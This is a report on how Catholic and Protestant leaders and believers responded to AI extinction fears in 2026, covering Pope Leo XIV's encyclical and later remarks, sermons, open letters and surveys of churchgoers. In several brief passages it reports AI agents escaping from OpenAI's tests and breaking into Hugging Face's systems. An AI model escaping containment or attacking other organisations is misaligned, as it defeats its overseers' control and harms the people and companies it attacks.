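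Much of the other testimony reached the public through people with a stake in it. Gonzalez was promoting a bill when she described her conversations with Trump voters, Mamo works for Democratic candidates, and Buchanan sells polling to Republicans. Even without inventing anything, each would more readily remember remarks that helped their case. People who invite a state senator into their living room to discuss data centers also don't represent their neighbors, who may have no opinion.

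The news also caused some of the worry that reporters then described. Kinder was reading social media when she became afraid, and Mariah started her petition two days after Coxon's post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that people had been giving similar warnings for some time. The surge of fear in September therefore owed a lot to how widely Coxon's warning spread, and not only to new evidence of danger.

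A fear that starts with a headline can be justified, since most people also learned about the coronavirus from the news. But it may not last. Concern about extinction fell for a while after the 2023 open letter. The fears that parents described in September 2026 could fade too, although this time they had also heard about AI agents that actually escaped from a test and attacked another company.

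## Catholic teaching: Pope Leo XIV's encyclical and later statements

Pope Leo XIV devoted his main document on AI, an encyclical published in May 2026, to dangers other than human extinction. Four months later, at a press conference on a plane, he said that people had to make sure AI never became able to destroy humanity. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter that ranks among the most authoritative texts a pope can issue, and remarks to reporters carry much less weight as church teaching.

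### The Vatican's earlier note on AI

The fear of extinction appeared in a Vatican document before Leo became pope. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. They argued that AI performs tasks without understanding them as a person does, and they discussed its effects on work, education, health care and war. In the section on weapons, they mentioned researchers who see an "existential risk" in AI that could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and wrote that this danger deserved serious attention.

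The passage is short, and a note from two departments ranks below an encyclical even when the pope approves it. It also arose from a discussion of autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, so it covers only part of what people now mean by the existential threat from AI.

Cardinals elected Leo XIV in May 2025, and he first raised the risks of AI on his third day as pope, according to Reuters' *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026). He took his name from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended workers during the industrial revolution and began modern Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV signed his own encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, and the Vatican published it on May 25, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo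 XIV* (2026).

### Where AI stands among the letter's concerns

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) begins with two stories from the Bible (paragraphs 7 to 10). At Babel, people who share one language and one plan build a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up scattered and unable to understand one another. In the Book of Nehemiah, the families of Jerusalem rebuild their city's ruined wall, each taking a section. Leo asks readers to choose between these two ways of building, and says the choice is not a "yes" or "no" to technology. Because the Babel story is about pride and a plan that leaves no room for differences, it suits a letter about power better than one about accidents.

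Paragraph counts give a rough idea of Leo's priorities. The letter has 245 paragraphs, and the table shows how he divided the chapters on present-day problems.

| Subject | Paragraphs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is and who should govern it | 97–111 | 15 |
| Transhumanism, human limits and grace | 112–130 | 19 |
| Truth, media and education | 132–147 | 16 |
| Work, the economy and families | 148–169 | 22 |
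| Addiction, surveillance and modern slavery | 170–179 | 10 |
| War and peace | 182–228 | 47 |

The paragraphs on AI itself make up about 6% of the letter, and those on war and peace about 19%. The 6% figure somewhat understates how much the letter discusses AI, which also comes up in the parts on schools, jobs and weapons. But in those parts Leo mostly treats AI as making an older problem worse.

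Leo calls the fear of large and rapid job losses "legitimate" in some places (151). He accepts that welfare payments may be necessary in an emergency, but he thinks people also need work for their dignity and their place in a community (149, 154). He wants companies that introduce AI to take verifiable measures to protect and retrain workers (156). The concerns American voters described to reporters in 2026 were much closer to these than to fears about superintelligence.

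His concern about inequality extends to the people who make AI possible. He describes workers, many of them young women, who label data and screen disturbing material for very low pay, and children who crush rock to extract minerals for electronics (173). He also mentions the energy and water that AI uses (101). This is Americans' most common complaint about data centers, though his concern is more the climate than electricity bills.

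Leo XIV warns that people may mistake a chatbot that imitates friendship for a person, but he considers it a greater danger that they will gradually stop wanting real relationships (100). Someone could know that a sympathetic chatbot is a program and still prefer it to a difficult relative.

Most of these subjects involve concentrated power. Leo writes that governments used to guide major inventions, but the main developers are now private companies with more resources than many governments (5). These companies decide who gets access and on what terms (95). AI also tends to give more power to those who already have money, expertise and data (108).

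### The case for slowing down and "disarming" AI

People who work on AI safety would recognize Leo's description of the technology. In paragraph 98, he explains that developers don't design every detail of a modern AI system. They create a framework within which it "grows," so the system is more "cultivated" than "built," and nobody fully understands what happens inside it. The usual argument about loss of control starts from the same fact, but Leo concludes that the world needs more research and more moral reflection. He also warns that anything written about AI may soon be out of date.

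In the next paragraph he denies that AI understands what it produces, or that it has a conscience or feelings. A system that lacks all of these could still threaten people by itself. Breaking into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 did not require the attacking agents to know "from within", in Leo's phrase, what theft is.

In paragraph 106 of the encyclical, Leo XIV argues that technology is advancing faster than the laws, institutions and public understanding that should govern it, so slowing down is sometimes a way of caring for people and not a rejection of progress. He wants robust laws, independent oversight and informed users, and he thinks that without them the companies that control data and computing power will effectively write the rules.

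He is writing there about *adopting* AI more slowly. A hospital slows adoption if it waits a year before letting AI read its patients' scans, while a company slows development if it delays training its next model. Dario Amodei's September essay called for slower development, which is more relevant to the fear of extinction. The models that escaped during OpenAI's tests included a research prototype that the company never planned to release, so greater caution among customers would not have stopped them.

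Many researchers hope to make AI safe through alignment, which Leo describes in paragraph 107 as the moralization of machines. He objects that making machines more moral won't be enough if only a few people decide what counts as moral. A company could make its model follow a list of values perfectly, and a billion people could then ask it for advice about marriage, politics and death. The model would be fully aligned, but the company's opinions would influence how a large share of humanity thinks. Leo wants people to be able to discuss these values openly and judge them by shared standards of justice. He also wants politics to be capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating."

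This argument assumes that alignment can work, but Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If the technical problem can't be solved, it won't matter much who wrote the list of values. The two concerns can still support the same policies, such as outside oversight. Leo does see some use in alignment, since he later calls it important to instill values and sound judgment in AI systems as far as possible (198).

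In paragraph 110, Leo uses "disarming" AI to mean more than taking it out of weapons. He wants to free AI from a race in which companies and countries seek ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets to dominate one another. He also rejects the assumption that technical power gives people a right to govern, and he wants to end monopoly control so that different cultures can debate and shape the technology. He adds that disarming AI doesn't mean rejecting it.

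The first part of disarmament would help with the fear of extinction, because competition is the main reason companies give for not slowing down on their own. The last part might increase the risk of bioterrorism. Leo wants AI to be "accessible," and he interprets Catholic teaching on sharing the world's goods as a call for universal access to technology (109). But if a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen, it is safer for fewer people to have unrestricted access to it. The few companies that worry Leo are also easier to inspect than thousands of small ones would be. He doesn't discuss this conflict, although his demand for oversight leaves room to share some systems widely and restrict others.

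### The criticism of transhumanism

Leo then discusses transhumanism and posthumanism, which he says are influential in some centers of technological power (115). Transhumanists hope to improve human beings through medicine, devices and algorithms. Posthumanists go further, he writes, and some expect humans and machines to merge or humanity to evolve into something else (116). He admits that both labels cover many different views.

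He objects mainly to the attitude behind these hopes, not to the use of technology as such. If people see human beings as something to perfect or surpass, they may find it easier to regard some lives as less useful or less worthy, and to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the weakest (117). He also thinks people mature through illness, failure and old age, which teach them compassion and dependence on others (118 to 120). Christians already believe in becoming "more than human," but through God's grace rather than engineering (127 and 128).

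A transhumanist could reply that people can want to cure aging without despising the old. Most people who take medicine want to overcome a limit, and that doesn't make them cruel. Leo XIV partly concedes this, since he says it is right to relieve suffering and welcomes technology that does so. His warning applies better to people who would accept harm to others for the sake of a superior successor than to everyone who hopes for a longer life.

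In this section, Leo comes close to the question of human survival when he writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed" (126). In context, he is rejecting an ideal that some people hold, in which humans willingly give way to something better. Someone worried about superintelligence could easily quote the sentence, but the usual fear of extinction is that AI would kill people who had no wish to be replaced.

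### Whether extinction or loss of control appears

In the encyclical's introduction, its chapters on technology, work and war, and its conclusion, Leo XIV never describes AI killing everyone, escaping from its developers or taking power for itself. The phrase "destroying all of humanity" in paragraph 194 refers to weapons, in a passage about nuclear arsenals. His warning that progress without moral growth can turn against humanity (paragraph 94) is a quotation from Pope Paul VI, who died in 1978 and was not referring to superintelligence.

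Human control matters more in the part on AI weapons (197 to 200), where Leo says autonomous weapons make war easier to start and less subject to human control. He forbids leaving lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to machines, and wants investigators to be able to reconstruct how any military system reached a decision, so that nobody can blame "the machine." These rules would reduce some risks of catastrophe, but their purpose is to keep people morally responsible for killing, and they would apply even if AI weapons always worked as intended.

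In paragraph 225 of the encyclical, Leo warns that when nobody knows who carried out a cyberattack, the victim may blame the wrong party or overreact. Two months later, Hugging Face at first didn't know whose AI had attacked it. The result might have been worse if the target had been a government that suspected a rival.

Leo may have left out extinction for several reasons. He writes that the church should not "fuel unfounded fears" or condone naive enthusiasm (14), and he may have considered the scenario too speculative for a document that Catholics will read for decades. He also says he isn't offering a complete account of AI, because authoritative ones already exist, including within the church (97). *Antiqua et Nova*, which has a passage on existential risk, is the obvious example, and he quotes it at length on work (150). The omission is therefore weak evidence that he dismissed the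 danger, though it does show that in May he thought other dangers deserved the space.

### The change in September 2026

From July 14 to 16, experts met at the papal estate of Castel Gandolfo for a Vatican summit on AI and nuclear disarmament that grew out of the encyclical (Adibuah, 2026, *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*).

Leo's first statements after Jacob Coxon's resignation repeated the themes of the encyclical. Reuters reported on September 21 that he had called for AI systems that don't foster divisions. Around the same time, he urged a conference in Rome to make innovation serve human dignity and the common good, according to The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns*. In another September address, covered in Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for ‘responsible and discerning approach’ to AI, climate change*,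 he called for careful judgment about both AI and the climate.

Pope Leo renewed his warnings about AI at a Vatican meeting on September 24. A Pakistani newspaper headlined its report *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (The News International, 2026). The subheading mentioned autonomous warfare and automation that could erode human dignity and global stability. The encyclical had already covered both subjects, and neither amounts to an apocalypse, so the headline probably reflected the mood of that month more than anything new the pope said.

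The next day he spoke in Paris at the headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. He told diplomats, academics and young delegates that people were discarding human dignity in the name of efficiency and productivity (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity ‘discarded’*). Euronews' *Pope* (2026) emphasized his warning that AI must serve people and not become an instrument of domination and injustice. As in May, he was warning about people using AI to dominate one another.

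He went further on the flight back to Rome on September 28, telling reporters that the concerns of many AI experts "should be taken seriously" and that he didn't think they were "fake news, as some have said." He urged the world to keep AI from reaching "a point where it could destroy humanity." The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) called this an apparent rebuke of President Trump, who had dismissed the fears as a hoax the week before. ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026) described the concerns as being about AI going rogue. The encyclical's chapters on technology and war don't discuss this loss of control.

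But he also told the reporters that he was not "in panic mode," according to *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe* (Dulle, 2026) in the Jesuit magazine America. He thought that enough people were seriously interested in preventing a disaster, but that they had to keep working. "We can't just sit back and pretend nothing's going to happen," he said.

At the press conference, Leo named the destruction of humanity as something to prevent, instead of repeating his usual points about dignity and work. That was a change of emphasis, but it is hard to tell how far his own view had changed, since he may have worried about it privately all along. Reporters chose the questions, and after three weeks of headlines about extinction they were bound to ask about it. He said that experts deserve a hearing without saying that they are right, and he gave no probability.

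### What he has said about a pause

Leo has supported slowing AI down more clearly than stopping it. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, wrote that Leo had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium." In the encyclical he defends a slower pace of adoption, asks for politics that can slow things down, and condemns the race for more powerful algorithms. He does not call for a halt to the development of advanced AI in those passages, or give the details a pause would need, such as which models it would cover, how long it would last and what would have to happen before work could resume.

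On the flight, Leo asked for "dialogue, study, investigation," an even milder request. A supporter of a pause could argue that study takes time and is pointless if companies keep racing in the meantime. That is a fair inference from the encyclical's argument that laws fall behind technology, but Leo did not draw it himself. His position is probably closer to Amodei's proposal for coordinated pacing than to the ban on superintelligence in Bernie Sanders's bill, though he worries far more than Amodei does about who holds the power.

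Leo has been more definite about international rules. In May he urged world leaders to adopt global rules for the AI industry, according to The News International. On October 30 he told AI researchers and experts at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

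That addresses a weak point in the encyclical. Leo wants many people to have a say in AI's values, but a slowdown works only if somebody can enforce it on companies in rival countries. In the encyclical he calls the United Nations essential and says it needs profound reform (226). If the institutions still had to be identified in October, no existing body could yet do what he wanted.

### Supporters and critics

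Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, praised the Vatican's "strong moral leadership" on AI, according to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence. He therefore has reason to welcome the pope's criticism of that race, although the pope hasn't endorsed all of his demands.

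Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of AI models, took part in the launch of the encyclical. The letter would be unusual marketing for an AI company, since Leo attacks monopolies, insists that private companies should not choose AI's values alone and says little that would make AI sound all-powerful. Still, people who suspect that AI companies use talk of danger as marketing may see Olah's presence as an example. Leo also describes AI as something that grows, but this description is common among researchers in Olah's field, so it isn't evidence that Olah influenced the text.

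Some of the sharpest disagreement came from technology investors and executives. In November 2025 Leo posted a message on X asking people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment, and the investor Marc Andreessen replied with a mocking meme, which he later deleted. The public seems to have been more sympathetic, since most voters in Toscano and Stone's survey agreed with the pope's statement. Leo returned to the idea in the encyclical, telling developers that every design choice reflects a vision of humanity (111).

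The other dispute was with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In September, Huang told CBS News he agreed with Trump that safety concerns about AI were overblown. Leo said on the flight that he had just read that Huang had announced a possible way to build guardrails into certain models. Leo was skeptical, saying of Huang that "he's the same one" who opposes limits and government regulation (The Straits Times).

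Huang's two positions are consistent, since an engineer can believe both that companies can make their products safe and that laws would only get in the way. Leo's skepticism about Huang's motives adds little to his better reply in paragraph 107 of the encyclical, where he argues that safeguards chosen by a company reflect that company's judgment, and that other people should be able to examine and change them.

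Catholic journalists differed in what they stressed. Dulle's headline gave equal weight to Leo's calm and his call for action. In the National Catholic Reporter article *Landing in Paris, Pope Leo says AI must serve, not dominate humanity*, McLellan (2026) placed the UNESCO speech in a debate about regulation in which several technology executives were "leading the charge." This was awkward for Leo, who wants companies to have less influence over the rules, because some of the people asking for regulation ran those companies.

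Leo XIV also expected some believers to object that the church should stick to religion. Leo XIII faced the same objection in 1891 and answered that preaching the Gospel can't ignore how people live (3). A narrower objection is that a pope has no expertise in machine learning. Leo XIV largely accepts this, and he repeats Pope Francis's view that on many specific questions the church doesn't claim to have the final word and should listen to an honest debate among experts (23). A Catholic can therefore accept everything Leo XIV teaches about dignity and power and still think Hubinger's 10% estimate is far too high.

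## Pastors and congregations: sermons, articles and surveys of believers

Protestants have no single authority to speak for them, and in the fall of 2026 their leaders interpreted AI in ways that are hard to reconcile. One pastor preached that it belonged to the end times, while a writer argued that God would not let machines exterminate humanity. Surveys reveal little about which view believers favor, because pollsters have mostly asked about AI in sermons and ministry, not about extinction.

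### A sermon about the end times

Pastor Joseph Hutchinson began a Sunday sermon that fall with the Book of Revelation, the source of many Christian beliefs about the end of the world, and soon turned to AI. "AI wants to be God," he warned his congregation at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. Hutchinson, 74, said that questions from the congregation had inspired the sermon (Higgins, 2026, *AI Has a God Problem*).

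Hutchinson, who has preached for roughly 50 years, said the anxiety he was hearing about AI outranked everything else, including wars and the economy. This is a strong claim, since he was preaching during the last years of the Cold War. But his congregation numbers only about 150, and he was comparing from memory. People may also take different worries to a pastor than to a pollster. In AP-NORC's October poll, far more adults named the economy than AI among the most important issues for their vote. Someone who votes on the economy can still ask a preacher about AI, which raises more questions about Revelation.

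Hutchinson also thought the public warnings made his own message more believable. He told Higgins that as more people predict doom, others conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. If so, Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger may have strengthened some people's faith in prophecy without changing what those people want Congress to do. Someone who believes that Revelation foretells AI may think no law can stop it, or may feel a duty to resist it anyway.

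The investor Peter Thiel has used the same kind of prophecy to make nearly the opposite point. In lectures, he theorized that the antichrist, a deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world, might gain power by exploiting hostility to AI (Chow, 2025, *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*). Andrea Sparks, who co-founded a Texas campaign against online child exploitation, was astonished to hear Thiel connect regulation with the antichrist. Belief in biblical prophecy therefore doesn't reliably predict someone's views on regulating AI.

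### Babel and God's rule over history

Other Christians compare AI to the Tower of Babel, the story that opens Pope Leo's encyclical. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister at Durham University in England, told Evangelicals Now that ever since Babel people have used technology to seek fame, fortune and security apart from God. Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister who works on AI ethics, saw similar overreach in AI, but he also found hope in the story as a reminder that God's plans for humanity continue.

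The comparison to Babel makes the builders' pride the problem, so it doesn't depend on how likely AI is to kill anybody. Wilkinson thought there was hype on both sides, from companies raising money for a utopia and from politicians and journalists who fear Armageddon, and he advised people to tread carefully. The comparison is weak because it fits almost any ambitious technology, including airplanes, and gives no way to tell which projects are dangerous.

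Joseph Mattera drew a different lesson from Babel in *AI will not have the final word over humanity*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Christian Post. He stressed that God confused the builders' languages and scattered them. He also cited the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus says that nobody would survive a coming time of destruction if it were not cut short. In Mattera's view, history ends with Christ and a renewed creation, so it cannot end with machines ruling over the ruins of civilization.

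If Mattera is right, AI will not cause human extinction, but it could still cause almost any lesser disaster. He accepts that people can cause enormous devastation, such as with nuclear weapons. A believer who agrees with him could expect AI to kill billions of people, and would have good reason to want safeguards. He also writes that no company, government or AI has the moral authority to decide whether humanity continues to exist. Coxon made a secular version of this point when he accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives.

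Faith of this kind might still make people less anxious. That may be why some Americans told YouGov in 2023 that an act of God was likely to end humanity but that they were not concerned about it.

### Whether to believe the warnings

Russell Moore, a writer for the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, took the industry's warnings seriously. He used to lead the public policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. His article is headlined *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (Moore, 2026). According to the subheading, the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and the question is why no one cares.

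Moore separates the executives' character from the truth of their warnings. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss them as marketing, because unlikable people with something to sell can still be right. But "almost beyond human control" is stronger than what some insiders had said, since Dario Amodei and Hubinger were both more worried about future models than current ones.

As a fellow evangelical, Moore might persuade some people whom the executives can't, such as the conservatives in Engagious's first focus groups. But he is a longtime critic of Donald Trump, and some conservatives distrust him too. He had been writing about AI for some time. In May 2024, after OpenAI launched a new model and a "robot priest" got into trouble for approving baptism with Gatorade, Moore (2024) warned in *A New Era of AI Is Here* that the church was not ready.

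The Christian scientists who spoke to Evangelicals Now were more doubtful. John Wyatt, a research scientist and member of the AI Christian Partnership, said that human extinction seemed "overblown." But he had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people. This is close to Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet, so the two men differ mostly about what might happen after that.

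David Watts, a biophysicist, went further, calling the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on materialism, the view that nothing exists except matter. He argued that superintelligence could completely replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, whereas people lived without electricity for millennia. He also expected rival factions of superintelligent robots to destroy one another.

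These arguments are weaker than Wyatt's. A person can fear superintelligence without thinking it inevitable. An AI system would not need an army of robots to kill people if it could help make and release a pathogen. People could in principle cut off its electricity, but modern cities depend on the same supply for water, food and medicine. A war between superintelligent factions could easily kill the humans caught up in it.

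Watts's point about materialism may matter more to believers, since many Christians think a real mind requires a soul. But a system can be dangerous without a soul or the understanding that Pope Leo says AI lacks.

Gavin Merrifield, the head of Christians in Science, was cynical about the companies' timing but accepted that AI "potentially endangers much." He also pointed out that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for many years.

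### War, work and children

Hutchinson's congregation worried about AI more than war, but Robert Maginnis thinks the two fears are connected. He is a national security specialist at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group. In *AI is arriving at the most dangerous possible moment* (The Christian Post, 2026), he argued that the greatest near-term danger may be machines that speed up conflicts in a world already at war, rather than machines that turn on people.

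That week the United States had first publicly acknowledged having weapons in orbit. The war with Iran had used up many American missiles, and the US and China were competing over AI. Maginnis wrote that commanders want AI because it helps them decide faster, but that it could also lead a nuclear power to make a terrible mistake faster. He noted that American and Chinese experts had proposed protecting nuclear command systems from AI interference, keeping people in charge of major cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for AI crises. Neither government had adopted the proposals.

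The danger Maginnis describes could be nearly as deadly as the one he sets aside, because a nuclear war might kill a large part of humanity.

In June, Pew found that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. Maginnis told The Washington Stand, in *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026), that women seemed more willing to question whether society was adopting AI too fast to govern it safely, and he called this "prudence."

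In 2025, the Christian leaders Chow interviewed worried mostly about families, work and the church itself. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas, led a discussion at his church about teenagers who confide in AI companions, and said he feared they would become increasingly isolated. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, interviewed 40 faith leaders about technology. Many disliked the rush to develop AI and felt it was leaving religious communities behind. A Christian Century columnist objected in *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises* that AI's promoters were asking people to sacrifice workers and the environment.

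In October 2026, The Christian Chronicle, a newspaper that serves the Churches of Christ, published *Is AI going to kill us?* (Ross, 2026), an interview that opens with the question "Is AI going to kill us all?" The interviewee, Wes Woodell, is developing a handheld device that could answer questions about the Bible in places without internet access.

### A tool for Christians to shape

Steele Billings is the president of Gloo AI, whose parent company sells software and AI tools to churches. He thinks Christians are "called to shape" AI and must not just watch, according to Christian Daily International's *Abundance or dystopia?*. He has a financial interest in this view, but his company has also created a benchmark that measures how AI contributes to people's well-being, and it runs a yearly event where programmers build tools to improve it.

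Christians who build such tools can influence what a chatbot tells a lonely teenager or a new believer. They have much less influence over whether the next frontier model escapes from a test, because that depends on how a few companies train and contain their models. Churches that fear losing control of AI can probably shape it better through laws than by building apps.

### Southern Baptist resolutions

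The Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission published a set of principles on AI in 2019, signed by more than 70 faith leaders, according to The Baptist Paper's *New ministry statement on AI released for Baptist pastors, ministers* (2026). In 2023, delegates to the Southern Baptists' annual meeting adopted a resolution on AI. They asked for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, but also saw "unprecedented opportunities for advancement" in new technologies, according to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*.

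A former head of the commission wrote in The Christian Post (2023) that the messengers had overwhelmingly approved the resolution on AI. Resolutions do not bind any Southern Baptist, but the former head called them a serious indication of what Southern Baptists agree on at the time.

In June 2026 the Southern Baptist messengers adopted 11 more resolutions, on subjects including immigration, assisted suicide and antisemitism. None was mainly about AI, judging by the list in Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026). The closest was a resolution on the importance of meeting in person, in which the messengers affirmed that digital tools cannot replace the gathered church.

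Just before the meeting, Southern Baptist leaders had released a separate document on AI, the Brentwood Statement. Its main drafter, Jason Thacker, wanted churches to engage with AI critically rather than simply embrace or reject it. The Baptist Paper lists human dignity, truth, trust and privacy among the statement's main themes. The leaders wrote it to help pastors use AI in ministry, so it was not about extinction.

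The messengers met in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face and three months before the September warnings, so their choice of topics is weak evidence of how Southern Baptists felt in the fall. They were not due to meet again until 2027.

### Letters to the president and Congress

More than a year earlier, a group of evangelicals and other Christians had raised the possibility of losing control of AI. On May 21, 2025, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical leaders, sent President Trump an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). About 30 others signed it, including the head of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination. The signers reminded Trump that Altman had called it plausible that AI would end the world. They opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control."

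The signers also told Trump that the United States had to win the AI race and that they did not want the revolution to slow down. The signers' demands would conflict if China came close to building superintelligence, because the US could not win a race to build it while refusing to take part. The demands fit together better if winning means having the best tools for curing diseases and solving practical problems, which the signers wanted to develop quickly. They asked for an advisory council that would include ethicists and people of faith, but did not explain who would stop a company that came close to building an uncontrollable machine.

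In November 2025, a coalition of 43 faith leaders asked Congress not to block state AI laws, as Chow reported. "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it," the Word & Wisdom Coalition (2025) wrote. It called AI a tool to use wisely and said it did not want Congress to halt progress. Another coalition, including the National Association of Evangelicals, asked the House to rein in chatbots.

AI safety groups helped publicize both letters. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, hosts the letter to Trump on its website, and Americans for Responsible Innovation hosts the one on state laws. Chris MacKenzie, who runs communications for Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Chow that faith leaders have "a real impact" on members of Congress who are guided by their faith. The signers may be sincere, and those who wrote to Trump clearly did not share the institute's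 wish for a pause. Still, the letters are better evidence of what some religious leaders were willing to sign than of what their congregations were asking for.

The signers of the November letter came from a wider range of churches. They included Christina Edmondson and Ekemini Uwan, founders of the Black Christian women's podcast Truth's Table, and Gabriel and Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition. Emma Petty Addams and Jennifer Walker Thomas signed as leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and one signer of the letter to Trump was a Latter-day Saint. None of these signers spoke officially for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and the signatures of Edmondson and Uwan don't show what the many Black denominations think.

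There is even less evidence on Jewish and Muslim views. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies helps run a weekly discussion of AI policy among religious leaders of many faiths, but Chow's article is about the Christians. The evidence is too thin to show whether Jews and Muslims share the Christians' views or are as interested in the subject.

### Surveys of churchgoers and clergy

In an online survey from September 2 to 7, 2025, Lifeway Research, part of the Southern Baptists' publishing house, polled 1,200 Protestants who attended services at least once a month. Lifeway's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, 28% were not and 11% were unsure, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. Concern was higher among Baptists (62%) than among Methodists (48%).

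The share was also higher among people with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among other churchgoers (55%). Lifeway counts people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agree with four statements about the Bible, evangelism and salvation. The overall figure of 61% implies that each group was about half the sample. With groups that size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so the 12-point gap is probably real.

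None of this measures fear of extinction, since a churchgoer who is concerned about AI's influence on Christianity may be thinking of false teaching or computer-written sermons. The pattern by age also differs. In YouGov's 2023 poll, adults under 30 were the most afraid that AI would end humanity, while in Lifeway's survey, people 65 and older were the least likely to say they were unconcerned about AI's influence on Christianity.

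Churchgoers were almost evenly split on whether they would value a sermon about how biblical principles apply to AI, with 42% saying they would and 43% saying they would not. About half of those under 50 wanted such a sermon, compared with a third of those 65 and older. Black churchgoers were more interested than White churchgoers (51% to 39%). The people who asked Hutchinson about AI may have been unusually keen, or the events of the following year may have increased interest.

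Lifeway also gave Protestant pastors a list of six possible problems with using AI in ministry. The table shows the share concerned about each, as reported in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026).

| Possible problem with AI in ministry | Pastors concerned |
|---|---|
| Its output contains errors that someone must edit | 84% |
| It is hard to make sure it uses only reliable sources | 81% |
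| Its programming may be biased | 76% |
| Users don't disclose that AI helped them | 62% |
| Its content may be plagiarized | 59% |
| God shares his word through people, and AI is not a person | 55% |

Lifeway did not include extinction in this list, so its absence from the pastors' answers reflects only what Lifeway chose to ask about. One in 10 of the pastors used AI regularly, and another third were experimenting with it.

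Barna, a Christian research firm, ran online surveys of 1,514 adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors that December (Barna, *New Research*). Barna found that 94% of pastors and 83% of practicing Christians were concerned about how AI interprets the Bible (Religion Unplugged, *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology*). About two-thirds of pastors worried that AI could displace their spiritual guidance, although few expected it to replace them outright (Christian Daily International, *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*). In another Barna report, 83% of church leaders were concerned about data privacy, but only 5% of churches had guidelines for using AI.

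It is also unclear how many Americans have heard a sermon about AI. *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (Alper, 2026) reports a Pew survey, conducted April 6 to 12, 2026, of 1,391 people who attend services at least monthly. Pew asked whether their clergy had recently spoken about seven political and social issues, but AI was not one of them. Two-thirds had heard about at least one of the seven, but only about 21% had heard their clergy discuss American military action in Iran. If so few had heard about a war, sermons about AI were probably uncommon that spring, though there may have been many others like Hutchinson's by the fall.

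Pew's survey suggests one reason a pastor's opinion of AI might influence listeners. Only 19% of regular attenders thought their clergy were mostly Republicans, and 8% thought they were mostly Democrats. Most of the rest saw a mix or didn't know. By late September, the parties disagreed sharply about how serious the risks of AI were, so a speaker whom listeners don't associate with either party could be unusually persuasive.

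Alper could not report separate results for Jews, Muslims, Buddhists or Hindus because there were too few of them. A religion accounting for 2% of the 1,391 attenders would have about 28 respondents and a margin of error of about 19 points. In a poll as large as YouGov's first of April 2023, which surveyed 20,810 people, a religion with 1% of adults would have about 208 respondents and a margin of about 7 points before weighting.

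The 2025 Lifeway and Barna surveys and Pew's April survey took place before the September warnings, so they cannot show whether those warnings frightened believers more or less than other Americans.

### Does being religious make people more worried?

A small study by Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, tested whether religious people are more worried about AI. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 AI issues from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), according to Travis M.'s *Study Report*. The researchers averaged each person's ratings and used a regression, a statistical method that separates the effects of several traits, to see which of 12 traits predicted the average. The traits included age, education, politics, religiosity and spirituality.

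People who were more spiritual tended to be slightly more concerned, and so were women. Religiosity made no significant difference. The 12 traits in the model together explained 8% of the variation in concern, so knowing how spiritual somebody is would hardly help to predict how much they worry about AI.

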